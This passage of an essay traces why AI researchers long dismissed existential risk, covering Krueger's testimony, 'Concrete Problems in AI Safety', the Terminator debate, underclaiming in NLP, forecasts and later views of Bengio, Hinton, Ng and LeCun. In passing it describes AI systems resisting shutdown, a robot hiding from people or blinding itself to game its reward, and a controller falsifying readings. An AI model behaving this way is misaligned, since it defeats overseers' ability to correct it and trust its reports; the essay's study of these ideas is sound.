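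Ridicule can keep people quiet, but these penalties were milder than Combe's. Krueger, for example, stayed in Bengio's laboratory for his doctorate. The politeness is also hard to interpret. Researchers at conferences often show little interest in each other's specialities, and many who answered the 2016 survey thought the problem was important but not urgent. Such researchers might have responded politely to Krueger even without a norm against the subject.

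Krueger's colleagues also had reasons for dismissing Bostrom and Russell that did not depend on science fiction. They often called Bostrom's book "philosophy", and they wrote Russell off as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that machine learning had displaced. Russell had co-written the field's main textbook and was hard to dismiss as an ignorant outsider, but deep learning researchers could still regard him as someone from the wrong part of the field.

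In his 2023 article for New Scientist, Krueger concluded that the main reasons for researchers' lack of concern were "cultural and historical". In his account, several rounds of optimistic hype had come to nothing by 2012, which led most researchers to stop asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence and turn to narrower tasks such as autonomous driving. When outsiders revived the question, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction, and this association with fiction gave researchers a reason not to return to the question themselves.

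#### How far to trust the account

Krueger is an advocate who has spent more than a decade trying to persuade other researchers, and most of his account comes from memory. The mailing-list argument is the best-documented part, because he quotes one of his own emails at length and gives the number of replies. His memory of who laughed at him, and why, is much harder to check.

Krueger was the doctoral student who said in 2016 that Bengio, LeCun and Ng had "moved". In the same comment, posted under *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, he reported "tremendous progress" in machine-learning researchers' attitude to existential risk. Asked about it some six years later, he answered that progress had continued at about the rate he had expected, or a bit faster. This is more cheerful than his recollections, though he was already pessimistic about whether attitudes would change fast enough.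 Krueger is the main witness for the norm, and by his account it was weakening within about two years of the headlines.

Another reader of the 2016 post, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, warned against thinking of Bengio and the others as on anyone's "side". He thought reducing their comments to an agenda was likely to cause misunderstanding.

### Other witnesses

Ariel Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, a podcast for the Future of Life Institute, said that researchers at the four White House symposia on AI she had watched that summer often stood up and were "very adamant" that the talks should cover only short-term issues. She said they definitely didn't want to think about superintelligence. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, had seen the same thing at one of the symposia and in many other conversations about AI.

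This is better evidence of a norm than Krueger's conference conversations, because the researchers were telling other people what to talk about, and because Conn was describing public events from a few weeks or months earlier. But she worked for an organisation that wanted more attention to long-term risk. The rule she described was about timing, and she didn't mention anyone objecting to science fiction. She found that as soon as these researchers described their own work, they brought up control and transparency, which matter for advanced AI too.

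Roman Yampolskiy writes in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that some senior researchers contacted the authors behind a paper on how somebody might deliberately build a malevolent AI after it was published, because they were worried about how such work might affect AI funding. He also lists, among further objections to study, the fear that important AI researchers will be angry and retaliate, but he gives no example of retaliation.

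Scott Alexander reported that a talk about breaking the taboo was among the best received at Asilomar in 2017, which also suggests that the taboo was real. All these witnesses either worried about AI risk themselves or spent much of their time with people who did. A professor who talked a student out of the subject would have had little reason to write about it, and students who gave up are unlikely to appear in the record. The testimony may therefore understate the taboo, but it may also exaggerate it, since people with unpopular views tend to remember snubs.

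### Did fiction put academics off?

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They suggested four historical reasons, one of which was that the idea first became popular as a science-fiction trope and that recent media reports had relied heavily on fiction, "a deterrent for some academics".

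Critch and Krueger cite two works for the idea's origins in science fiction, but none for the claim that it deterred anyone. Because the claim is partly Krueger's own, it doesn't independently confirm his other testimony. It may still be right, since both men knew many of the academics in question.

Their other reasons are at least as plausible. One is that keeping humanity safe involves so many people, now and in the future, that it is a difficult goal for any single researcher. Another is that computer scientists had no culture of writing about the possible harms of their inventions. They quote a group of computing researchers who in 2018 compared this habit to doctors writing only about a treatment's benefits and not its side effects. This would explain why papers rarely discussed extinction, and also why they rarely discussed ordinary harms, which nobody associated with *The Terminator*.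 The remaining reason is that most work relevant to extinction also helps with smaller problems, so researchers explain it in terms of those.

Yampolskiy's explanation is more psychological. He thinks it "likely" that many AI researchers have "Terminator-aversion", which leads them, knowingly or not, to equate every mention of AI risk with Hollywood. He blames sensational press coverage for this. He offers no survey, interview or example of a researcher who had this reaction. The idea is one of about 35 entries in his classification of objections to concern about AI, and most of the others are arguments about timing, technology or priorities.

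His paper documents plenty of ridicule. Critics had called concern about AI "crypto-religious", "paranoid" and "Terminator-like fantasies". But the people he quotes include writers and psychologists as well as AI researchers, so the insults don't show how colleagues spoke to each other.

Yampolskiy was also doing boundary work. He compares sceptics to people who deny climate change, and argues that most experts on AI are the "wrong experts" because they don't specialise in safety. The boundary has kept moving since then, and researchers whose subject once seemed disreputable now decide what belongs in it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that people in AI safety often treat research on algorithmic bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal or outside their field, even though it aims to reduce harm from AI.

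### Wording that more people could sign

The open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute in January 2015, was an early and very successful attempt to avoid the association with fiction. Its signatories recommend research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and add that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They mention "potential pitfalls", but not extinction, superintelligence or machines resisting control.

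CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reported that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter at the start. More than 8,000 people eventually signed, including LeCun, Etzioni, Hinton and Bengio. Bengio signed even though, in Krueger's account, he sent his students an article criticising the letter. The wording was broad enough for both Bostrom and LeCun to sign. Few engineers would object to machines doing what people want, so a signature is very weak evidence that someone accepted the alignment argument.

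The argument itself was in the longer document attached to the letter, later published as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It begins with jobs, driverless cars, privacy and software verification. An early section gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt in order to clean it up again, which makes the first half of the alignment argument without resembling science fiction.

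The second half comes near the end, in a section on long-term control. Russell and his co-authors call avoiding interruption a "natural subgoal" and warn that a system would "rationally avoid" being deactivated or altered. They say that acquiring resources may be another. They introduce superintelligence last, mainly by quoting the 2009 Asilomar panel and Stanford's long-term study of AI, which is the source of the only sentence about a threat to humanity.

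They also avoided forecasting. They argued that the chance of building such systems only had to be "non-negligible" to justify a modest amount of research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. Somebody who thought human-level AI was a century away could agree. Their caution didn't prevent all hostility, and in the conclusion they protest against people who had called the agenda "anti-AI".

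In his email to Bengio's group at the time, Krueger complained that the document failed to convey the urgency of the problem, probably as "a deliberate move to gain wider support". But he quoted its passage on shutdown to show his colleagues that parts of it were darker than the press article suggested. The cautious document gave him a respectable source for the claim that a machine might resist being switched off.

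### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., June 2016) went further in separating the technical problem from the frightening story. It noted that public discussion had dwelt on extreme scenarios such as superintelligent agents with misspecified objectives. It argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that invoking them could lead to imprecise speculation. It defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, such as a wrong objective or a careless learning process.

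They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- **Negative side effects:** It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking:** It switches off its vision so that it won't find any messes.
- **Scalable oversight:** It has to learn which stray objects are rubbish without asking someone about each one.
- **Safe exploration:** It should experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
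- **Distributional shift:** It takes habits it learned in an office to a factory, where they may be dangerous.

The first two are versions of the badly specified goal. Suppose the robot gets 10 points for moving a box across the room and loses 1 point for every second it takes. The direct path takes 4 seconds and breaks the vase, while the path around it takes 5. The direct path scores 6 and the longer one scores 5, so the robot breaks the vase. Subtracting 2 points for a broken vase fixes this, because the direct path then scores only 4.

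But an office contains many other things the robot could damage, and the designers can't list them all. One general solution is to penalise any difference between the room now and the room at the start. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that this simple penalty, though meant to make the robot safer, would also give it a reason to stop other people from changing anything. If the robot loses a point for each object out of place, and somebody is about to come in and move three chairs, it can avoid losing 3 points by taking one second to lock the door.

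The second half of the alignment argument was still there, but it was easy to miss. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions only in passing that a machine might stop people from shutting it down, calling this "an interesting problem in its own right". One of its examples of reward hacking is a cleaning robot that hides when people are around so that they can't tell it about new messes, a harmless version of the power-plant controller that falsifies its readings.

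Dario Amodei gave his reasons in the same podcast where Conn described the symposia. He had read Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and found them "quite thought provoking". But he thought that researchers studying how machine learning goes wrong should, for now, stick to existing kinds of systems. He had seen speech recognisers fail on unfamiliar accents, and he knew of the Google photo program that had labelled Black people as gorillas. These are scientific reasons that would have made sense even without science fiction about robots.

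The paper's public announcement dealt more with the subject's reputation. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Chris Olah (2016) wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". MIT Technology Review reported that some experts thought speculation about superintelligence was harming the field, and that Google was trying to find a "middle way". Both motives probably played a part, since avoiding extreme scenarios made the problems easier to study and easier to mention at a machine-learning conference.

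The approach worked. Krueger says the paper and the first AI safety workshop at a top machine-learning conference brought the subject some legitimacy. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) says the paper turned the concerns of philosophers like Bostrom into a technical research agenda. This somewhat resembles how physiologists adopted parts of phrenology without Combe, though Amodei was open about what he had read.

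One drawback was that somebody could now work on AI safety for years without discussing why a capable machine might resist correction. When Critch and Krueger complained in 2020 that technical agendas didn't discuss existential risk at length, they were partly describing the result of this success. The absence of the word "extinction" from technical papers is therefore poor evidence that the researchers who wrote them had dismissed the danger. If there was a norm, it may have changed what worried researchers wrote more than what they worked on.

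### Keeping the Terminator out of the picture

The Future of Life Institute addressed the film scenario on a web page for the general public about myths of advanced AI. It classed the fear of machines becoming evil or conscious as a myth, and said the real worry was competent machines whose goals differ from ours. It added that such a machine wouldn't need a robot body, since an internet connection would be enough. Reporters could quickly understand and use this distinction, but it offered little to a critic like LeCun, who already understood it and expected engineers to catch any mismatch in goals.

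Russell tried to control the pictures that ran with his interviews. He told Danny Fortson, who interviewed him for the Times of London about his book *Human Compatible*, that he refused interviews until the journalist agreed "not to put a Terminator on it". Fortson found this a little ironic. In 2017 Russell had helped to make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny armed drones hunt down student protesters and politicians. Russell was using fiction to warn about autonomous weapons, a danger that does involve killer machines, while trying to keep fiction out of the argument about alignment. A newspaper reader might not have distinguished between the two subjects.

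The rule lost Russell a few interviews at most, but it didn't achieve much. Fortson admitted at the end of his article that his newspaper had recently illustrated a review of Russell's book with a Terminator robot.

#### The case for accepting the comparison

Some people worried about AI thought this effort was a mistake. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer using the name skluug argued that advocates should tell the public that AI risk is like *The Terminator*. The essay was prompted by a podcast in which the journalist Kelsey Piper said that stories about robots that deeply loathe humanity had damaged work on AI risk. In skluug's view, the film and the real concern rest on the same two ideas, that AI may become more powerful than people and that it may not share our goals.

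According to skluug, critics of the comparison also misremember the films. Skynet attacks out of self-protection rather than hatred. In the first film it sees all people as a threat, and in the second it fights back when its operators try to shut it down. skluug takes this self-protection to be an instrumental subgoal. That reading is reasonable but generous, because in the alignment argument a machine protects itself so it can finish some task, and the lines skluug quotes don't mention one.

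The essay's other arguments are about persuasion. Films about asteroids helped win support for programmes to detect them, so films about AI might do the same. People think *The Terminator* is silly largely because a machine exterminates humanity in it, and an advocate who fears extermination can't leave that out. If he says the danger is nothing like the film and then describes something very similar, his listeners may suspect him of hiding something. skluug called the usual denial of the resemblance "fundamentally dishonest".

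Readers raised several objections:

- Machine-learning engineers and policy experts are busy, practical people who may stop listening as soon as an idea sounds silly. They might also assume that the speaker got the worry from a film.
- The films place the danger in humanoid robots and spend most of their time on fights that people can win. Against a far more intelligent machine there might be no fight.
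- Someone who pictures a metal skeleton will look for the wrong solutions, since the real work is a technical problem for researchers.

skluug accepted that the charge of dishonesty had been too strong, because whether one thing is "like" another is largely a matter of judgement. The two sides also had different audiences in mind. skluug wanted broad public support of the kind that climate policy has, but conceded that public concern about the climate had followed agreement among scientists, which didn't yet exist for AI. If researchers have to be convinced first, the objection about engineers matters most, and Russell's caution makes sense even if the film would work better on voters.

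One reader suggested testing the rival messages on focus groups, which would have been more informative than the advocates' guesses about what puts people off. Another, who often explained AI risk to newcomers, said that mentioning *The Terminator* seemed to make the danger feel more real to them, and that they easily set aside the time travel. He had repeated the complaint that Skynet was nothing like the real concern before he watched *Terminator 2* for the first time and was embarrassed to find that the two were not so different.

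## Playing down results to avoid hype

Researchers' dislike of hype could also affect their technical papers, which few members of the public read. In *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution* (2021), Samuel Bowman, a natural language processing (NLP) researcher at New York University, argued that attempts in his field to avoid hype often led to "underclaiming", which means describing AI systems as less capable than the evidence shows. He agreed that hype was a real problem and cited the headlines about Facebook's bargaining chatbots as one example. The paper was published at ACL 2022, a leading NLP conference, as "The Dangers of Underclaiming".

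The most common reason researchers gave for not worrying about AI risk was that dangerous AI was far off. If opposition to hype led to papers that made existing systems look weaker than they were, those papers could have supported that belief, even among researchers who never thought about *The Terminator*.

### Old failures and misleading tests

Bowman's first case is reading comprehension, in which a system reads a passage and answers questions about it. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added to each passage a sentence that looked like an answer to the question but wasn't. The added sentence often misled the systems of the time, and their scores dropped sharply. Other researchers kept citing this result for years as if it described current technology.

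By 2019, systems handled misleading sentences better. On one of Jia and Liang's two test sets, a 2017 system had scored 39 out of 100, and a 2019 system scored 69. On the other, the score rose from 50 to 77. The newer system had closed about half the gap to a perfect score on each set. It still made many mistakes, so a paper could truthfully have reported that misleading sentences remained a problem. But a reader who saw only the 2017 result would have thought the problem was much worse than it was.

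Bowman also looked at ten papers on how language models behave from NAACL 2021, another NLP conference. None of them studied a model newer than summer 2019, so all ten left out GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced in 2020. Ten papers is a small sample. If a quarter of all such papers had used a newer model, a random ten would still have included none about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06). Leaving out GPT-3 also had an innocent explanation, since researchers could use it only through OpenAI's service and could not examine its internal workings. Studying an older model is underclaiming only when researchers write as though their findings apply to the best models available.

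His third case is about tests that researchers build from a model's errors. Suppose systems A and B each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and researchers make a new test from the 100 questions that A got wrong. A necessarily scores zero on this test, while B scores 50% if it also got half of those questions wrong. Both systems get 90% on ordinary questions, but a reader who sees only the new test will think that both are poor and that B is much better than A.

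In Potts's *Podcast episode* (2023), Bowman told his interviewer and former doctoral adviser, the Stanford linguist Chris Potts, that finding out what breaks a model is extremely valuable. But he objected to people collecting the failures, publishing them as a standard test and then reading the scores as measures of ability. He preferred to count how many attempts it takes to make a model fail, which measures how robust the model is.

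To prevent such mistakes, Bowman proposed that anyone reporting a model's failure should state what kind of model it was, whether it was significantly weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. He deliberately didn't extend this rule to successes. Reports of failure go out of date sooner, because developers try to preserve what one generation of models does well and fix what it does badly.

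### The harms Bowman feared

Bowman thought underclaiming could do harm in two ways, even though it might seem responsible if it discourages people from trusting machines too much.

Researchers who play down results may lose credibility when they warn about damage that AI is already doing. If they say a system can't do a task that people use it for every day, those people have a reason to ignore the researchers' next warning, which might be about a hiring program that really does discriminate against women.

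The second is that society may prepare badly for more capable systems. Bowman explained to NLP researchers why many people considered such systems dangerous. He described both halves of the alignment argument, then two further concerns. The companies or governments that first built such systems might become almost impossible to hold to account, and dangerous behaviour might be hard to spot inside a neural network. He didn't consider any of these arguments conclusive, but he knew of no straightforward refutation.

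Underclaiming matters because preparing for stronger AI systems takes time. If researchers routinely describe current systems as weaker than they are, they will also underestimate how soon stronger ones might arrive. Bowman feared that this would encourage the complacency in Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars. He also thought that if the argument about AI risk was wrong, the field should still engage with it, because correcting it could free up money and reduce the risk of needlessly strict regulation.

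Bowman had a reason to look for underclaiming. When he shared a draft online with people who worked on alignment, he described it as an attempt to introduce NLP researchers to concerns about AI risk. He believed, from conversations at conferences, that a large majority of these researchers either didn't know the arguments or didn't see their relevance to language models. His motive doesn't affect the scores on Jia and Liang's test, which anyone can check, but it is a reason to look more carefully at his explanation for why researchers kept citing the old scores.

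### Was hype the reason?

One reader of the draft accepted Bowman's criticism of particular papers but doubted that their authors were trying to combat hype. The reader wrote that academics underclaim in many fields, including fields with hardly any hype. They want earlier methods to look bad so that their own look better, and they want to show that their work solves a real problem. They are also careless with citations and keep citing the usual paper on a point without checking whether it still applies.

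These motives fit several of Bowman's examples better than his own explanation does. One 2020 paper cited Jia and Liang's result to show that existing systems had a flaw, then presented a method for fixing it. Somebody trying to dampen expectations would hardly say that AI can't do something and then announce a system that can. Another paper was a broad review that had probably just copied an old description.

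A second reader pointed to Delphi, a system trained to make moral judgements. Its developers reported that it scored 91% on their test while GPT-3 scored 52%, about what guessing would achieve. But GPT-3 scored about 84% when given a few examples and somewhat better instructions, so most of Delphi's apparent lead came from how the developers had asked GPT-3 the questions. They left the 84% result out of their summary, and they stood to gain from making GPT-3 look weak.

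Bowman replied that this all sounded right and was close to what he had written in an earlier draft. He had switched to the explanation based on hype partly because it was the most charitable. He was about to criticise many colleagues, and thought they would be more likely to keep reading if he assumed they meant well. He admitted that the result was "a little bit too charitable" and attributed implausible motives to some of the authors. He still defended the explanation, arguing that a large and growing share of NLP research consisted of analysing models or building datasets, and that researchers with no new method to promote have less reason to disparage the old ones.

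Bowman also gives a third explanation for underclaiming in his paper. High scores on popular tests had often led to disappointment when people tried to use the systems, so he thought it was rational to treat new successes with extreme scepticism. A researcher who had learned this scepticism from experience might underclaim without wanting to correct anyone's picture of AI.

The paper is therefore good evidence that researchers understated AI systems' abilities, but it offers little evidence that they did so to oppose hype. The 2023 interview provides some better evidence about motive. Bowman told Potts that he had occasionally heard researchers say outright that overstating a system's abilities was deeply irresponsible, while understating them was "excusable or even desirable". He still believed this attitude was largely a reaction to hype from industry and companies like OpenAI.

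Potts felt the temptation to play down results himself. He often received emails from people with unsuitable plans for AI systems, and gave the imaginary example of somebody judging job applicants with a model trained on film reviews. He felt an urge to tell such people "No way", even though this "might be under-hyping", because it could prevent real harm. But he was talking about advice to strangers, and he agreed with Bowman that researchers should describe systems accurately to one another. He said he winced when people cited a 2017 paper to claim that models can't handle negation.

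The hype both men had in mind was exaggerated promises about useful products, and neither mentioned killer robots as a cause. If that hype led researchers to underclaim, this would support the broader idea that opposing hype distorted their judgement of AI, but not the idea that they were reacting to *The Terminator*.

### Later audits of research papers

Larger studies have since confirmed that research papers lag behind the technology. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models on tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education. It compared the strongest model in each paper with the most capable one publicly available at the time of testing. The typical paper was about 10 points behind on an index of AI capability, somewhat more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers didn't give a test date, so Gringras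 and Salahshoor usually had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers with a usable date, the typical gap was only 3.5 points.

The gap was also growing. In about 9% of the papers from 2025, the strongest model tested was GPT-3.5 or older. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested, which is the mistake Bowman's rule was meant to prevent.

Gringras and Salahshoor also looked for signs that researchers had chosen weak models to deflate expectations. If they had, papers with negative conclusions should have been further behind than papers with positive ones. After adjustment for field and year, the difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from zero. This is evidence against deliberate selection of weak models, but it doesn't rule out that researchers underclaim when they describe their results. Gringras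 and Salahshoor say they don't know why researchers chose the models they did, but mention cost, access and publication delays as possibilities.

Slow publication seems to be only part of the reason studies test old models, at least in medicine. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, found that the average time between a model's release and the publication of a study about it rose from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen in mid-2026. Randomised trials used especially old models, but 62% of these trials tested a model family that its developer no longer updated, compared with 16% of preprints. Trials of current model families were no further behind than other studies of them, although there were only 22 such trials. Bin Tareaf and colleagues concluded that the choice of model mattered more than the time it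 takes to run a trial.

A study of an old model can still be correct. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) audited 40 publications in which the newest model was typically about nine months old. It points out that a benchmark result can mislead after 20 days if its authors state it as a fact about "AI". Researchers can also study what models do badly without underclaiming. By 2025, according to *LLLMs* (2025), more than 30% of papers on large language models dealt with their limitations. People need some of that work to use the models safely.

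### Forecasts that were too low

If underclaiming left researchers with too low an opinion of current AI, we would expect them to have underestimated future AI too. A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute provides some evidence. It brought together "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, and experts on various threats to humanity. The table gives the average probabilities they assigned to results that AI systems later achieved, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

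| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

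The experts underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more, and most of them had no AI papers to write or field to defend. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same order when he checked forecasts against the following 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. If a habit of resisting hype in AI research were the main cause of low forecasts, the experts' forecasts should have been the lowest.

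People who take AI risk very seriously have also underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, gave a median prediction that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from about five when she made the prediction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative. She had mostly extended the past trend, but progress had sped up.

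Some predictions were too high. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described superintelligence arriving within about three years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two of the scenario's writers (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. A group of 421 forecasters, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, did better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. But they expected 62% on a test of hacking skills where AI reached 82%.

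Low forecasts don't seem to explain much of the disagreement about danger, either. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions settled so far had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was. This is only a rough test, because those questions also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons.

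## Why some critics changed their minds after 2022, and what others say now

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Bengio and Hinton were warning that AI could cause human extinction, but LeCun was not. The reasons Bengio and Hinton gave for changing their minds help test whether a reaction against science fiction hype had kept them calm. They should have cited that reaction if it had, or the new systems' abilities if they had been calm because they thought dangerous AI was far off.

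### Bengio's account

Bengio was still correcting the press after he had joined the people warning about AI risk. He began his 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, by disputing a 31 May headline in which the BBC reported that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He wrote that he had never said so.

In 2019 Bengio read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible*. He wrote that he understood its argument about misaligned AI "intellectually" but hadn't digested what it meant for his own career. He still thought AI research was on a good course and that existential concerns would matter "only in a distant future". Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He also assumed that human-level AI would work quite differently from existing methods, which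 made safeguards hard to design in advance. He was glad that some people studied safety, and he kept trying to give neural networks deliberate reasoning, which he calls "system 2" abilities.

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. But within a month or two its command of language impressed him, and GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better. He thought its designers had probably made no fundamental changes and had mainly used more computing power and more or better data. This undermined his assumption that human-level AI would need unfamiliar methods. He now expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

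Later that year, in an interview with the journalist Garrison Lovely, Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, Bengio described the change as the result of adding one belief to another. Russell's book had persuaded him that nobody knew how to make human-level AI safe, and ChatGPT persuaded him that it might arrive soon. To see how much the second belief matters, take some invented numbers. Suppose he had thought in 2019 that human-level AI had a 5% chance of arriving within 20 years, and that if it did, there was an 80% chance that nobody would know how to control it. The chance of both would have been 4%. If the first figure rises to 90%, the chance of both rises to 72%, even though his opinion of Russell's argument hasn't changed.

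Bengio also named psychological motives. He wrote that researchers want to see themselves as good people doing useful work, so they dismiss the thought that their work may be destructive or take comfort in reassuring arguments. He had been "looking the other way" himself. He mentioned that he often thought about his 20-month-old grandchild, and warned that people on both sides, including him, were prone to confirmation bias and self-serving bias. In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026), he called the problem "motivated cognition" and said it had affected how he saw his own research until he thought about whether his children would have a future.

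These motives support the explanation based on careers, because they would have influenced even a researcher who had never encountered hype about AI. Bengio doesn't include hype among the reasons in his essay. He mentions science fiction only when giving general advice. He points out that nuclear power and spaceflight were once science fiction, and says that ridiculing other people's views as science fiction is incompatible with an open mind. According to Krueger, Bengio had once said that people worried about AI read too much science fiction, but the essay doesn't mention this.

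Bengio may have left hype out of his explanation because it had affected how he talked about the risk more than what he believed. He may also not have recognized its influence, or may have preferred to cite new evidence because it is a more respectable reason for changing one's mind than getting over an irritation with journalists. But he did admit to protecting his self-image, which is no more flattering than such an irritation.

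His memory of those years is also incomplete. He told Lovely that he "didn't really pay too much attention" to Krueger's concerns, though he had written 11 of the 66 replies in their mailing-list argument. He also said he might once have answered a question about very intelligent machines with "we'll just build them so that they will do what we want." Many of the researchers Vael Gates interviewed in 2022 gave much the same answer, which has nothing to do with robots or consciousness.

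### Hinton's account

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, and the New York Times published an interview with him on 1 May. According to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, he said a few people had believed AI could become more intelligent than humans, but he and most others had thought this was "way off". He had thought it was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer believed that.

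AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reported that new language models, particularly GPT-4, had changed Geoffrey Hinton's mind. He told people to compare the technology with what it was five years earlier and imagine the same progress again. Fortune (2023) quoted his fear that nobody could easily stop "bad actors" from using AI for bad things, a worry about misuse that doesn't depend on a machine pursuing a flawed goal.

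In another interview that May, which the blogger paserbyp (2023) reposted, Hinton said he left Google partly because he was 75 and found technical work harder, and partly because he had changed his mind "a lot" about how the brain compares with digital intelligence. According to Bengio's summary of a talk in Cambridge, Hinton's argument was that a machine working on the same principles as human intelligence would automatically surpass it, because computers calculate exactly and can exchange what they have learned far faster than people can.

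Bengio puts the speed of human speech at 39 bits per second. A fairly small neural network might have a billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each, or 16 billion bits. Reading them out at the speed of speech would take about 13 years, while a connection carrying 10 billion bits per second would copy them in 1.6 seconds. Unlike a thousand students, a thousand copies of a system could each study different material and then pool the results.

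Hinton's reasons, like Bengio's, concern the technology and how soon it will arrive. His case is a weaker test of the causal claim, though, because he hadn't written one of the well-known rebuttals about killer robots. It shows that a leading researcher could stay calm for years because of his forecast, but not that forecasts explain what Brooks or Ng wrote.

### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed it. Hinton and Bengio were listed first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other leading AI companies.

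The open letter of January 2015 had avoided the word "extinction", so both LeCun and Bostrom could sign it. A signature on the new statement is much stronger evidence of the signer's views, because it endorsed the idea that AI could cause extinction, which newspapers had illustrated with metal skulls. But the statement doesn't explain how extinction would happen. Someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign it while rejecting the alignment argument. The signatures of company heads also gave critics a new reason for suspicion, since their companies were selling the technology they called dangerous.

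### Ng after 2022

Andrew Ng replied within about a week in *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter in his newsletter, The Batch. He respected Bengio and Hinton, but didn't understand how AI could lead to extinction. He compared the warnings with those of Musk, Gates and Hawking about ten years earlier. He wrote that the current wave of fears "feels similar to me", though it was more intense and prominent scientists supported it.

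This is some of the best post-2022 evidence for the causal claim, because Ng judged the new warnings by the earlier publicity. He also praised an essay by the investor Marc Andreessen about moral panics over new technology, and gave examples of his own, such as the fear that elevators would cause brain fever. Past false alarms are a fair reason to be cautious about new warnings, but a list of only false alarms can't show how often such warnings turn out to be wrong.

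Ng promised to keep an open mind and asked worried people how they thought extinction could happen. In October, he reported in The Batch (2023) that some had described a criminal making a biological weapon, and others an AI system that drove humans to extinction "inadvertently". The second answer requires no malice, so Ng had heard a version of the concern quite unlike the film scenario. He still called the claims sensationalist and said they would do serious harm.

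That December, Ng told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century, according to Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 800 deaths. The 5% median in AI Impacts' surveys would mean 400 million. Anyone who accepts Ng's figure has good reason to work on other problems, so his priorities follow from his estimate and need not come from confusing AI risk with science fiction.

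Ng nevertheless now talks more directly about the film scenario. In 2015 he was best known for saying that the problem was too far off, like overpopulation on Mars. In October 2024, in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he wrote that experts who described an AI takeover were relying "less on science than science fiction". In September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science". AI had become far more capable in the meantime. If researchers were mainly reacting against hype, their doubts should have become firmer as the hype grew, and Ng fits that prediction fairly well.

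### LeCun after 2022

LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that an AI takeover was only science fiction and then gave technical reasons, according to the Korean article *Yann LeCun: “AI rule over humanity is science fiction”* (Park, 2026). He said that current AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge outside mathematics and software, and that it doesn't understand the physical world well enough. He thought it impossible for a superhuman machine to appear suddenly and take control, because AI improves gradually and in many separate areas. He expected AI development, with proper standards, to be safer than building jet aircraft.

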